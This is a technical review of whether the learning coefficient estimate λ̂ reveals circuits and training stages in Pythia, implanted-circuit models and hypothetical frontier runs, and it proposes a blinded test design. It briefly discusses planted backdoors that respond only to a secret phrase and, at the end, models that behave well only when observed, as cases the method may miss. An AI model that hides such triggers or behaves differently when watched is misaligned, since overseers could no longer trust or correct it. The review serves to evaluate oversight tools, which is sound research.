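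The value of nβ also limits how large λ̂ can get. Since λ̂ is the average rise in loss multiplied by nβ, a λ̂ of 150 at nβ = 30 means the disturbed copies have an average loss 5 higher than the trained model's, which divides the typical probability of the correct token by about 150. A λ̂ of 300 would mean a rise of 10, and a model that guesses evenly among 50,000 tokens has a total loss of 10.8. So even with a perfect sampler, λ̂ at this setting could hardly exceed a few hundred unless the copies did worse than guessing evenly.

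This undermines reading λ̂ as a measure of complexity, because a measure capped at a few hundred can't reflect the complexity of a model with billions of parameters. It also means that the copies behave very differently from the trained network. The compression test used a tolerance of 0.5, a tenth of the rise that gives a λ̂ of 150. The theory connects the two quantities in the limit of small disturbances, and neither measurement is close to that limit.

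Comparing λ̂ between checkpoints of one model is safer than comparing it between model sizes, because Urdshals and colleagues kept the sampler's settings fixed only within each model's training. They assumed that any distortion would affect all of a model's checkpoints alike. Between models, they changed the sampler's step size, from 0.001 at 14 million parameters to 0.000003 at 6.9 billion.

### Smooth curves above 70 million parameters

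The λ̂ curves are uneven in the models with 14 to 70 million parameters, but in every larger model λ̂ rises smoothly with the training step. This is a more serious problem for using λ̂ to identify stages of training than its doubtful absolute values, because a smoothly rising curve has no bends or plateaus to mark where one stage ends and the next begins.

The curves are smooth partly because they start late, at step 2,000. By then, a Pythia model has seen about 4.2 billion tokens, nearly as many as the small language model saw in all of its training. Four of the small model's five stages were over after about 1.7 billion tokens. If larger models go through similar stages after a similar amount of text, these curves begin after the stages have ended. Hoogland and colleagues also found no clear stages in the rest of their run. The smooth curves therefore don't show that λ̂ would miss the early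 stages in a large model.

However, models still change after step 2,000. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed individual attention heads through the training of Pythia models, including name-mover heads. These help complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" by attending to the right name, Mary, and copying it. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head took on this role after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly lost it at about 30 billion, around step 14,300. Other heads took over, and the model's performance on the task stayed stable.

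Biderman and colleagues found that after step 65,000, models with 2.8 billion parameters or more began to do better on questions whose terms appeared more often in the training data. This link was absent at earlier checkpoints and largely absent in smaller models.

Both changes happen during the period that the λ̂ curves cover, but the curves rise smoothly through them, so an analyst with only the whole-model curve would have missed both. The first may have left λ unchanged. The second may not show because, as Murfet guesses, many unrelated changes average out in a large model.

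At step 90,000, the 14-million-parameter model had a very large λ̂, which Urdshals and colleagues attributed to unstable training. A sudden jump in λ̂ may therefore help developers spot a damaged checkpoint, though they would probably notice the damage in the loss as well.

Wang, Tang and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, took a different approach and found more detail in the Pythia checkpoints. They measured how well a model's recent weight changes predict its next ones, separately for each type of weight. In the 70-million-parameter model, they found a series of changes that differ by weight type and layer and don't correspond to any single event in the loss curve. They make no claim about circuits, but their result supports measuring the parts of a larger network separately.

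### What a curve costs

Estimating the learning coefficient once for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model took about 3.5 hours on an H200, a data-centre graphics processor. Estimating it for all 154 checkpoints would take about 540 hours, or 22 days on one processor. A company that trains frontier models could easily pay for that, even if its model were much larger.

Restricted estimates take more compute because each part of the network needs its own run. The 6.9-billion-parameter model has 1,024 attention heads. If a run for one head takes as long as a run for the whole model, measuring every head on one processor would take about 3,600 hours at a single checkpoint and 63 years at all 154 checkpoints. Researchers would therefore need to know in advance which few heads are worth measuring. The smallest Pythia models are far easier to measure, since the one with 70 million parameters has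 only 48 heads.

### Dating a circuit without the coefficient

The compression study compares λ̂ with another property of the whole network. A stronger test would compare restricted estimates with the time a known circuit formed. The Pythia models suit this test because researchers have traced several circuits in them without using λ̂.

Tigges and colleagues looked for the circuits that perform four simple tasks in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One task was to complete the sentence about John and Mary. Another was to complete a phrase like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They scored every connection between components by how much the loss would change without it, and kept the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80 per cent of the model's performance. They then checked when heads with known roles appeared during training.

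Most models acquired induction heads soon after 2 billion training tokens, and name-mover heads between 2 and 8 billion. Model size made little difference. In the John and Mary task, the way the heads worked together stayed much the same over training, even as individual heads changed roles. This is the best evidence so far that circuits found in small models recur in larger ones. It supports link 3 for circuits, but not for λ̂. The tasks are also easy enough for small models, and Tigges and colleagues warn that results may differ on more complex tasks.

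The test itself could go as follows.

1. Before estimating anything, researchers choose a score for induction and a threshold that counts as its onset. They apply the score to every head at every checkpoint, and confirm the result by disabling the heads and checking whether the model stops continuing repeated text.
2. A second group, which doesn't know the scores, receives restricted λ̂ curves for the heads that became induction heads and for other heads in the same layers. It has to say which heads changed and when.
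3. The researchers compare the two sets of dates, and count the false alarms as well as the hits.
4. They repeat the test with other seeds and sizes.

The control heads are essential because the learning rate is still rising early in training, and Lau and colleagues found that it affects λ̂. A bend in λ̂ around step 1,000 in all heads would therefore be weak evidence about induction.

Different scores for whether a circuit has formed can also give very different dates. In the single-author preprint *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested when information about the correct answer becomes available inside Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity, could read this information almost perfectly at step 1,000 in every model. But in 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, pushing the activity in the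 probe's direction changed the answer no more than a random push of equal size. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the outputs didn't separate right from wrong answers well until the last checkpoint. Dating a circuit with a probe could therefore put its formation too early by most of a training run, so the test needs a score that involves intervening in the network.

Lists of connections make poor ground truth too. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for one task, copying an earlier sequence. They varied how common the tokens were and repeated each extraction three times. The circuits had different connections but did the same job, and parts found with rare tokens also worked for common ones. In the models with more than 70 million parameters, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 per cent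 of the performance. Scores for what the heads do are safer to compare with λ̂, because an analyst who uses the connections from one extraction could mistake noise in the extraction for a change in the network.

### Whether the checkpoints are close enough together

Converting token counts into steps shows how well the public checkpoints cover each event.

| Event in Pythia | Tokens seen | Step | Nearby checkpoints |
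|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads appear | From about 2 billion | From about 950 | 512, 1,000, 2,000 |
| Name-mover heads appear | 2–8 billion | 950–3,800 | 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 |
| A name-mover head in the 160-million model loses its role | 30 billion | 14,300 | 14,000, 15,000 |

The checkpoints are too far apart to track the formation of the induction circuit. An interval of 1,000 steps covers 2.1 billion tokens. In the small language model, the whole circuit formed during stages LM3 and LM4, which together lasted about one billion tokens. A Pythia model could go through both stages between one checkpoint and the next. If λ̂ fell and rose again in that interval, as it did in the small model, the checkpoints would not show it.

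*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes an example of this problem. The public checkpoints suggested that the model was learning induction, but they were too far apart between steps 1,000 and 10,000 to show how. The paper therefore reports on a newly trained 14-million-parameter Pythia model, saved every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. Because the data order and hardware differed, this is a new run and not a more detailed view of the original.

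In the new run, the induction scores of the relevant heads began to rise just before a measure of influence between repeated groups of tokens did. Like λ̂, this measure comes from sampling perturbed copies of the network, but it tracks how the losses on different tokens vary together. The experiment comes closest to the proposed test, showing that a sampling method can pick up induction at about the right time in a Pythia-type model. However, it doesn't include restricted estimates of λ̂ for the heads, and no published study seems to compare such estimates with independently dated circuits in Pythia.

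Parc's checkpoints are close together, but its runs end at about 2.1 billion tokens, roughly where induction heads appear in most Pythia models. Covering the whole event would therefore require training new models, which is affordable at 14 million parameters. Training several seeds would also show how much the onset varies. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that previous-token heads, the first half of the induction circuit, appear at roughly similar checkpoints in different seeds of the 14-million-parameter model. If induction onsets are that similar, a curve could match them all by bending at the same step in every run. Varying the data so that induction forms earlier or later would make the test harder to pass by accident.

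The name-mover head that lost its role is a better target for the existing checkpoints. It lost the role between two checkpoints only 1,000 steps apart, about 7 per cent of the training up to then. The model's performance on the task stayed nearly unchanged, so this is the kind of hidden change that λ̂ is supposed to reveal. A test would check whether the handover appears in the restricted curves for that head and its replacements but not in those for uninvolved heads.

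*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, reports that researchers have matched changes in λ̂ to known events only after training, and that nobody has yet used λ̂ to predict a transition before it happened. The blind test would not do that either, but the analyst would at least not know the answer in advance.

### Duplicate files in the 2.8-billion-parameter model

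Anyone who runs such a test on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model should first check the files. *Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026) reports that the checkpoints labelled 54,000 to 64,000 contain the weights from step 143,000, the end of training, and that one outdated file appears under 77 labels. The project reported both faults to the maintainers. Xun also found corrupted checkpoints for this model by hashing each file and looking for duplicates. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) left this model out because its checkpoints and the order of its training data didn't seem to match.

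In a λ̂ curve, these duplicates would look like a real stage of training. If λ̂ is higher at the end of training, the curve would jump at step 54,000, stay level for eleven checkpoints and drop back at 65,000. A program that detects stages would mark this plateau as one. The drop would coincide with the step after which Biderman and colleagues reported a change in the larger models, so an analyst could easily mistake it for confirmation of that change.

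Urdshals and colleagues included this model and found a smooth curve. They may have used only labels outside the faulty range, or undamaged copies, but they don't mention checking the files. Since the eleven duplicates hold identical weights, differences between their estimates would show how much λ̂ varies from sampling alone.

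## Implanting a known circuit in a larger model

A blind test on the Pythia models would rely on circuits that researchers traced after training, and their account of a circuit can be wrong or incomplete. Researchers could instead implant a known circuit. There are several ways to do this, and confirming that the circuit is there gets harder as models get larger.

### Compiling a program into weights

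*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into transformers without training. The programs are written in RASP, a language with two kinds of instruction. One changes the value at each position separately, as a layer of neurons does. The other selects positions and averages their values, as an attention head does.

The main example computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are x. For the input x, a, c, x, the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiler works in six steps.

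1. It traces the program as a graph. Here the tokens feed a variable that is 1 for x and 0 for anything else, and that variable feeds the share.
2. It lists every value that each variable can take.
3. It translates each instruction into a block of neurons or an attention head.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers, so that each one runs after the blocks it depends on.
5. It reserves separate dimensions for each variable in the residual stream, the list of numbers at each position that all layers read from and add to.
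6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The resulting network has a 14-dimensional residual stream, and one attention head and one layer of neurons do all the computation. Every weight has a known purpose, so the ground truth is complete. But most of the weights are exactly zero and no two variables share a dimension, which doesn't happen in trained networks. Vaintrob's objection about exact zeros therefore applies here too, and a good λ̂ would prove little more than it did for linear networks.

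Lindner and his co-authors also used gradient descent to compress compiled networks into fewer dimensions, which makes them more realistic. The example network still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A compressed sorting network also reached nearly perfect accuracy, but its layers' outputs no longer matched the original's (their cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match). It had started to store each number's target position in a different format. After even this limited training, the program no longer described the network exactly. Lindner and his co-authors advise treating tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

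### Training a network to carry a circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) swap activations between inputs while training an ordinary transformer, which forces it to compute in a prescribed way.

In the sentence about John and Mary, John gives a drink to Mary. One part of the prescribed circuit finds the repeated name, here John, and a later part suppresses it. During training, the program replaces the first part's activity with its activity on a second sentence, in which Mary is the repeated name. If the network uses this part as prescribed, its answer should switch to John, and training penalises any other answer.

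This alone isn't enough, because the network can compute part of its output outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap the activity of the components there and penalise any change in the output. Without this second penalty, those components did affect the output.

The collection has 86 networks, 85 with circuits from compiled programs and one with a simplified version of the name circuit. The 16 main networks passed both kinds of swap on every held-out input. But the networks are tiny, and each does only one task. The one with the name circuit has six layers, four heads per layer and a residual stream of 64 numbers.

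When Gupta and colleagues replaced a component's output with zero instead of its average, components outside the circuit mattered too, probably because they add a constant that the rest of the network relies on. SGLD perturbs these components' weights along with all the others, so they can add to λ̂ even though the circuit diagram leaves them out. The networks also had very small gradients, possibly because training continued until every swap succeeded. If so, λ̂ could reflect the training method as well as the circuit.

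### Distilling a program into GPT-2

In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) moved compiled programs into GPT-2 Large (about 774 million parameters) by training it further on the sum of three losses. The first rewards correct answers on the task. The second rewards a residual stream from which a linear map can recover the compiled program's variables. The third penalises changes in the model's predictions on ordinary web text. At the program's last layer, they also shuffled the rest of the residual stream across examples, so that the model had to rely on the implanted variables.

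The accuracy on each task was high:

| Program | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Perplexity on Shakespeare (569.7 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking that brackets balance, ignoring the order of different types | 0.0% | 99.9% | 569.9 |
| Adding two numbers | 0.1% | 95.0% | 572.4 |
| Counting the letter x | 0.0% | 99.2% | 571.4 |

The implants did almost no damage to ordinary prediction, as measured by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. One run took about ten hours on a single graphics processor.

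It is less certain that GPT-2 runs the programs. In the bracket model, noise along the implanted variables reduced accuracy more than equal noise in random directions, but Vergara-Browne and Soto report this test only for brackets. They also tested strings made up only of x's, which the counting program would solve perfectly. The model with that implant got 21.9 per cent right, less than a model that was only trained on the task (33.3 per cent). On additions that carry a digit all the way to the left, the implanted model got 47.8 per cent right, though its program handles these too.

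The bracket implant held up well, scoring 96.6 per cent on sequences that lack only their last bracket and 98.5 per cent on sequences up to three times as long as those in training. The compiled program can't process those longer sequences, so even the best implant doesn't compute exactly what its program does. The program used as ground truth is therefore closer to a well-supported hypothesis about the implant's circuit than to a full specification of it. These results come from one random seed.

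### Sparse networks and bridges to dense ones

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero. The network learns its own circuit instead of being given one, and the circuit is small enough to read.

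To find the circuit for a task, the researchers removed parts of the network until only the smallest set that could still do the task remained. Averaged over 20 simple coding tasks, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss. Dense models are the usual kind, in which nearly all weights are nonzero. The circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has nine connections.

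The strongest check tested a prediction that a circuit for nested lists would fail on very long lists, because it counted brackets by averaging over the whole text and long lists dilute the average. The full sparse model did fail on them, and so did dense models of similar ability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many single weights in weight-sparse models have explanations, which is not true of a dense control, the 70-million-parameter Pythia model.

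Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to build a sparse frontier model. They therefore trained bridges, which translate between the activity of a sparse model and that of a dense one, layer by layer. In a pair of four-layer models, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code ends in a colon, had a weaker effect.

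A bridge matches activity, but λ̂ depends on weights, so knowing which activity in the dense model carries the quotation mark doesn't tell an experimenter which weights to change. To measure λ̂ in the sparse model instead, the experimenter has to decide whether the sampler may change the zero weights. If it changes them, the sampled copies are no longer sparse, but if it keeps them at zero, λ̂ describes only a small part of the weight space.

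### Selecting an algorithm through the data

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) changed the training data to change λ̂ and then looked at which algorithm new networks learned. This is an intervention, which the correlations in small networks can't provide, although it didn't involve implanting a circuit.

The task is to decide whether a sequence of up to 40 brackets is correctly formed. The training data contain no sequences such as ")(", which have equal numbers of both brackets in the wrong order. Two algorithms therefore fit the data perfectly, Nested, which checks the order, and Equal-Count, which only compares the two totals. Testing a network on the missing sequences shows which algorithm it has learned, since Nested rejects them (accuracy near 1) and Equal-Count accepts them (accuracy near 0).

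When two solutions have the same loss, the free-energy formula favours the one with the lower λ. Wang and Murfet estimated how λ̂ would respond if one training sequence got slightly more weight, a quantity they call susceptibility. They did this for 1,024 sequences, in three networks that had learned Nested and three that had learned Equal-Count. Under simplifying assumptions, the best way to favour Nested is to give each sequence extra weight in proportion to the gap

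χ(Equal-Count) − χ(Nested)

where χ is the susceptibility. Sequences with a large positive gap make Equal-Count more complex relative to Nested.

The sequences at the two extremes were "almost nested" and "almost equal". Almost nested sequences are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, and should raise λ for Nested. Almost equal sequences have totals of opening and closing brackets that differ by two, and should raise λ for Equal-Count. The researchers generated thousands of each, used them to replace 37 and 67 per cent of the original incorrect sequences, and trained 100 new networks on each dataset.

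| Training data | Intended change in λ̂ | Measured change in λ̂ | Mean accuracy on the missing sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" | Up for Nested | Up for Nested, hardly any for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" | Up for Equal-Count | Down for both, most for Nested | 0.497 |

The first intervention worked as predicted, and all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. The second moved the networks in the intended direction, but λ̂ did not change as predicted. Wang and Murfet suggest that the theory holds only for very small changes in the data, and this intervention replaced two thirds of the incorrect sequences. They also measured λ̂ only on 15 networks from the original training, so its values in the 200 networks that the intervention produced are unknown.

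This is the best evidence so far that λ̂ is related to the choice between algorithms, but there may be a simpler explanation. Comparing the totals is enough to reject an "almost nested" sequence, so training on thousands of them rewards exact counting and could push a network towards Equal-Count regardless of λ. A third dataset, with as many new sequences chosen another way, would have tested this, but Wang and Murfet don't report one.

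The size of the effect also doesn't match the theory. With 200,000 training sequences, a difference of 1/2 in λ should change the odds between two equally accurate solutions by a factor of 200,000^(1/2) ≈ 447. One would then expect nearly all networks to reach the same solution, but after the second intervention they were roughly split. The estimates used an nβ of 100, where the standard setting would be about 16,000, so λ̂ may not measure the λ in the formula.

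In a second experiment, on the small language model with the induction circuit, Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find the tokens most closely tied to induction. When they ignored those tokens in training, induction heads hardly formed. When they gave those tokens four times the weight, the heads formed earlier, and there were often three instead of one or two. The experiment gives researchers a way to move the onset of a natural circuit, which they need to test dates of onset. The effect itself is unsurprising, since a model needs repeated text to learn to continue repeated text. Computing the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

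### The missing measurement

Nobody seems to have published a λ̂ measurement for an implanted circuit in a large model, although work on models with planted backdoors may contain one under another name. The closest work studies a circuit that arose naturally. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) traced how the billion-parameter Pythia model matches brackets, then measured how tightly the loss constrains each component's weights at all 154 checkpoints.

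Their results suggest caution about any implant test. At the usual settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. A spring strong enough to prevent this left an estimate that reflected only the spring, so they used small disturbances. The measure closest to λ, a count of constrained directions, had a correlation of 0.47 with changes in a component's importance outside the circuit but only 0.09 inside it. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the circuit's components growing stronger along directions that the loss already constrained. The same could happen with an implant, and λ̂ would then miss most of its growth.

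### A blinded design

The test could combine the methods above in a Pythia model.

1. Resume training from a public checkpoint and save the model every 100 steps. At a secret, randomly chosen step, switch on the losses that Vergara-Browne and Soto used to implant the bracket program.
2. Start a twin run from the same checkpoint with the same text. It gets equally many bracket sequences, but with random answers, so that it has almost nothing to learn from them. A third run practises the task with correct answers but without the prescribed program.
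3. Repeat this with programs for one, two, four and eight types of bracket. The program counts each type separately, so its size grows with the number of types. Vary how often bracket questions appear independently of the size.
4. Date each implant without λ̂, by swapping activity as in InterpBench. Fix the threshold for "working" in advance, as in the Pythia test.
5. Have someone remove the labels and give only the λ̂ curves to an analyst, who says which run in each pair has the implant, when it formed, in which layers, and which implants are larger.
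6. Give a second analyst only the loss curves.

An analyst guessing on ten pairs of implant and twin would get nine or more right about 1 per cent of the time. The analyst with the loss curves tests the sceptic's objection that almost any measurement would do. λ̂ has added nothing if that analyst does just as well.

The third run tests whether λ̂ can show how the model handles brackets, or only that the model learned something about them. If λ̂ changes equally with the prescribed program and with ordinary training, it shows only that the model learned something.

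### Whether the implant would rise above the noise

The following calculation is illustrative. The sampler setting and the whole-model value are similar to those Urdshals and colleagues reported for Pythia. Everything else, including the noise, is assumed.

Suppose nβ is 30, λ̂ for the whole model is 300, and repeated estimates at one checkpoint have a standard deviation of 1 per cent, or 3. Suppose also that the implant lowers the loss on only one token in a thousand, by 3 nats, which makes the correct answer there about 20 times as likely.

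If the disturbed copies lose the implanted ability entirely, the ability adds only 30 × 0.001 × 3 = 0.09 to λ̂, while the noise in each estimate is 3. The rare abilities in the small language model also had little effect on λ̂. For the difference between the runs to reach twice its standard error, each run needs 2 × (2 × 3 / 0.09)² ≈ 8,900 estimates.

| What the researcher measures | λ̂ without implant | Noise | Added by implant | Estimates per run |
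|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model, implant matters for 1 token in 1,000 | 300 | 3 | 0.09 | 8,900 |
| One head that the implant needs, same text | 10 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 10 |
| Whole model, implant matters for 1 token in 10 | 300 | 3 | 9 | 1 |

For the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the first row would take about seven years on one processor for a single pair of checkpoints. The two runs can also differ for reasons unrelated to the implant. More estimates would not help with that, but more pairs of runs would.

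Restricted estimates make the test feasible, but the analyst needs a good idea of where to look. On text without brackets, the implant adds nothing to λ̂, because breaking it doesn't change the loss. The same would be true of a planted backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase. An analyst could try 50 kinds of text, one of which contains brackets, but at least one of the other 49 would probably cross a threshold of two standard errors by chance.

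The 0.09 depends on how much loss the implant saves, not on how complicated its circuit is, which is a problem for the size comparison. A program for eight bracket types would add the same amount if it answered as many questions equally well. The design therefore varies size and frequency separately. If λ̂ follows only the frequency, it measures how useful the implant is and can't be read as a measure of complexity, even though the analyst can detect the implants.

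### How far a result would carry

Failure would be more informative than success. If an analyst can't find a circuit that someone deliberately implanted, even with a known start and a twin run for comparison, there is little reason to trust a report of finding one in a frontier model without either. Given what Ji and colleagues found, though, the analyst would first have to rule out the sampler as the cause of the failure.

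A successful test would apply only to circuits like the implant, which are small, exact procedures that a special loss trains into a model over a short period. Natural abilities can form differently. The Pythia model that Ji and colleagues studied learned to match brackets gradually and only partly, and at the end of training it ranked the correct closing bracket first in about 60 per cent of cases. A sharp bend in λ̂ when an implant forms wouldn't show whether λ̂ bends at all for an ability that grows this slowly, even when the task is the same.

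## Reading a curve from a frontier training run

Suppose a lab saves 200 checkpoints while training a frontier model, and a team computes the estimated learning coefficient, λ̂, at each one. The curve climbs steadily, levels off around checkpoint 120, and then climbs faster than before. The head of safety asks what happened inside the model around checkpoint 120.

The team has no list of the model's circuits and no exact λ, and it can't afford a second run to see whether the bend recurs. It has to reason from networks others have tested, so it needs to know how its model differs from them.

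### The largest models anyone has sampled

No one seems to have published a λ̂ curve for a frontier model, though laboratories may have measured some privately. In November 2024, Hoogland said on the AXRP podcast that Timaeus wanted to scale its tools up to frontier models "as quickly as possible". The largest models that Ji and colleagues list are the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and a reward model with 9 billion. Urdshals and colleagues published a curve for the Pythia model, but there is none for the reward model.

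A reward model scores a chatbot's answers. Developers train it on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred, then train the chatbot to earn high scores. Such models tend to overrate long and heavily formatted answers. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, tried to correct this in a model built on Google's Gemma 2. They sampled disturbed copies of the trained model, as one does to calculate λ̂, and used them to calculate how giving each training pair more weight would change the copies' loss on a benchmark. Then they reweighted the pairs to favour plain correct answers and retrained the model.

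Accuracy, averaged over five runs, rose from 42.4 to 56.6 per cent on questions where the wrong answer is longer or more formatted. It fell from 87.6 to 73.6 per cent on questions where style favours the right answer, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The same weights also reduced the bias in Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, without new sampling.

This is the best evidence that sampling around a model of this size yields usable information, because accuracy is measured independently of the method. In the 2024 exchange about the small language model, Murfet asked the sceptic whether verified findings about fine-tuning would count, and the sceptic answered that a clear gain in predicting a model's behaviour would. The reward model result is the closest to that so far. Still, the target and the main score came from the same benchmark, and on a second benchmark accuracy fell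 by 1.4 points. The technique is also closely related to influence functions, an older way of tracing behaviour to training examples, so its success is only weak evidence for the learning coefficient. The result also leaves open what a bend in the curve during training means, because Wang and colleagues studied how a finished model responds to its data.

### Size and architecture

One estimate for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model took 3.5 hours on one processor. If the frontier model has a trillion parameters and computing time grows in proportion to size, one estimate for it would take roughly 500 hours. Estimates for all 200 checkpoints would take about 100,000 hours, or four days on 1,000 processors. But the Pythia estimate used only 100 sampling steps. With the 50,000 steps that Lau and colleagues used for their largest linear networks, the same 1,000 processors would need almost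 six years. The team will therefore use short sampling runs, and its estimates may be too low by an amount it can't determine.

The height of the curve also depends on the temperature. Ji and colleagues calculated how many directions in weight space the loss constrains in each component of the billion-parameter Pythia model. As one would expect from Vaintrob's objection, they found no gap between the strongly and weakly constrained directions. When they made the threshold for counting a direction as constrained a hundred times lower, the count grew about sixteenfold and was still rising.

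Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which some layers contain many separate blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. None of the tested cases uses this architecture, and nobody seems to have published λ̂ for a model that does.

First, a small change in the weights can make the router send a token to a different expert and cause the loss to jump, whereas Watanabe's theorems assume a smooth loss. For small enough changes the routing stays the same, and λ describes the model with that routing fixed. The sampler takes larger steps, so its copies of the model may route many tokens differently.

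Second, each expert processes only some of the tokens. With 64 experts and two per token, an expert handles one token in 32 on average. Suppose a weight's loss would be 100w² if every token used it, and its true λ is 1/2. At the Pythia settings of nβ = 30 and γ = 300, the estimate is 0.48. If only one token in 32 uses the weight, the loss is about 3w² and the estimate drops to 0.19, although the true λ is still 1/2. If the router later sends that expert twice as many tokens, the estimate rises to 0.28 even if the expert's own weights don't change. The estimates for the experts that lose those tokens fall, but the changes need not cancel. The whole-model curve could therefore bend because the router redistributed tokens among the experts.

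### Data that change during the run

Because λ depends on the data, the team has to decide which text to use for the estimates. Suppose engineers raised the share of code around checkpoint 120. If the team estimates λ̂ on whatever mix the model was then training on, the curve can bend at the switch even though the weights are the same just before and after.

One remedy is to use the same set of text throughout. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) justifies a fixed loss of this kind for its own task, where the best solutions are the same for every mix of training situations. That justification doesn't carry over to language models, whose best solutions change with the mix because a model of limited size has to compromise between prose and code.

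The estimate can be negative when the evaluation data have a different mix from the training data. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and its loss is w² on prose and (w − 1)² on code. Trained on a mix with 10 per cent code, it settles at w = 0.1. At the Pythia settings, the estimate on that mix is 0.08, which is positive but far below the true 1/2 because a strong spring holds the disturbed copies near the trained weight. On a fixed set with half prose and half code, the best weight is 0.5. The disturbed copies drift towards it and fit the set better than the trained model does, so the estimate is −1.4.

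Even when the mix doesn't change, a frontier model is not at a minimum of its loss, because developers stop training while the loss is still falling. Ji and colleagues avoid both problems by replacing the loss with the difference between a copy's predictions and those of the checkpoint itself. No copy can match the checkpoint better than the checkpoint itself, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum of this difference on any text, and the estimates can't be negative.

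The ordinary loss rewards correct predictions, while the substitute penalizes a copy of the checkpoint whenever its predictions differ from the checkpoint's, even where the checkpoint was wrong. So a confident mistake constrains the weights as much as a confident correct prediction. The free-energy formula also uses the loss on the training data, so a team that uses the substitute gets a cleaner curve with a weaker link to the theory.

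### Training on rewards

After training a model on text, laboratories usually continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model acts, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat highly rewarded actions. There is no fixed dataset, because the model generates its own data and its behaviour changes as it learns. The free-energy formula doesn't cover this case as it stands.

Elliott and colleagues rebuilt the formula with regret in place of loss. Regret is the gap between the highest average reward that any weight setting can earn and the average reward of the current one. Since older versions of the model produced most of the recorded runs, they weight each run by how likely a candidate model would be to produce it, relative to the model that did. A run that the old model produced half the time and the candidate would produce a tenth of the time gets a weight of 0.2. With that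 correction they prove that

F ≈ n · G(w\*) + λ · log n

where G is the regret on the recorded runs and n is the number of runs. The trade-off between accuracy and complexity therefore has the same form as before.

The proof assumes that no run can earn more than the best policy (rule for choosing actions) earns on average from the same starting point. This holds if actions have fixed consequences and some setting of the weights gives an optimal policy. It fails when outcomes depend on chance. For example, if a gamble gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and refusing it gives 0.4, the best policy is to gamble, which earns 0.5 on average, but a lucky run earns 1. A mathematics problem with an automatic check could meet the condition, but an agent that searches the web or talks to users often won't.

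They tested the theory on a game in which a mouse has to reach cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. In some episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in others it can be anywhere. The game has only 14,520 states, so they could calculate the regret exactly and compare the network's policy with known strategies without using λ̂. With 25 random seeds, they found three phases.

| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean λ̂ (standard deviation) |
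|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left, with equal probability | 28 (6) |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 (47) |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese, wherever it is | 329 (85) |

λ̂ rose sharply at each transition while the regret dropped. This is a real success in a setting with independent ground truth, but the researchers chose the training settings that most often gave two transitions, and the regret already showed both of them.

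The second phase matters most for safety because a designer who wanted a mouse that seeks cheese would have one that seeks the corner. Training might stay there because the formula can favour a simpler policy with more regret until n is large enough. If the second and third policies differed by 0.1 in regret and one took the mean estimates at face value, the formula would favour the corner-seeker for roughly the first 20,000 runs. But a λ̂ of 126 doesn't show that the mouse seeks the corner, or even that a more complex policy is still to come.

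In the third phase λ̂ declined in every run, although the policy and the regret hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues attribute the decline to a simpler internal representation of the same policy. For someone using λ̂ to detect changes in behaviour, the decline is a false positive.

Weighting past runs also gets harder as they get longer. The mouse had short runs and few moves, but a language model's answer can be 1,000 tokens long. If a disturbed copy of the model gives each of those tokens a probability 1 per cent lower than the original did, the answer gets a weight of about 0.00004. If each probability is 1 per cent higher, the weight is about 21,000. A handful of answers would then dominate the average.

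### Cases that people could check anyway

In the 2024 exchange, the sceptic also objected more broadly that, in every small-network case proponents cited, researchers could have answered the relevant questions by ordinary experiments. The sceptic argued that a method has to prove useful where such experiments are impossible, and that the validated cases don't resemble those situations.

If the bend at checkpoint 120 reflects an ability that the team can test, they can directly compare the checkpoints before and after it. But the bend may reflect something they can't test, such as a tendency to behave well only under observation. No validated case shows how such a change affects λ̂, because nobody has a model that is known to scheme in this way and whose internals they could use to test the method.

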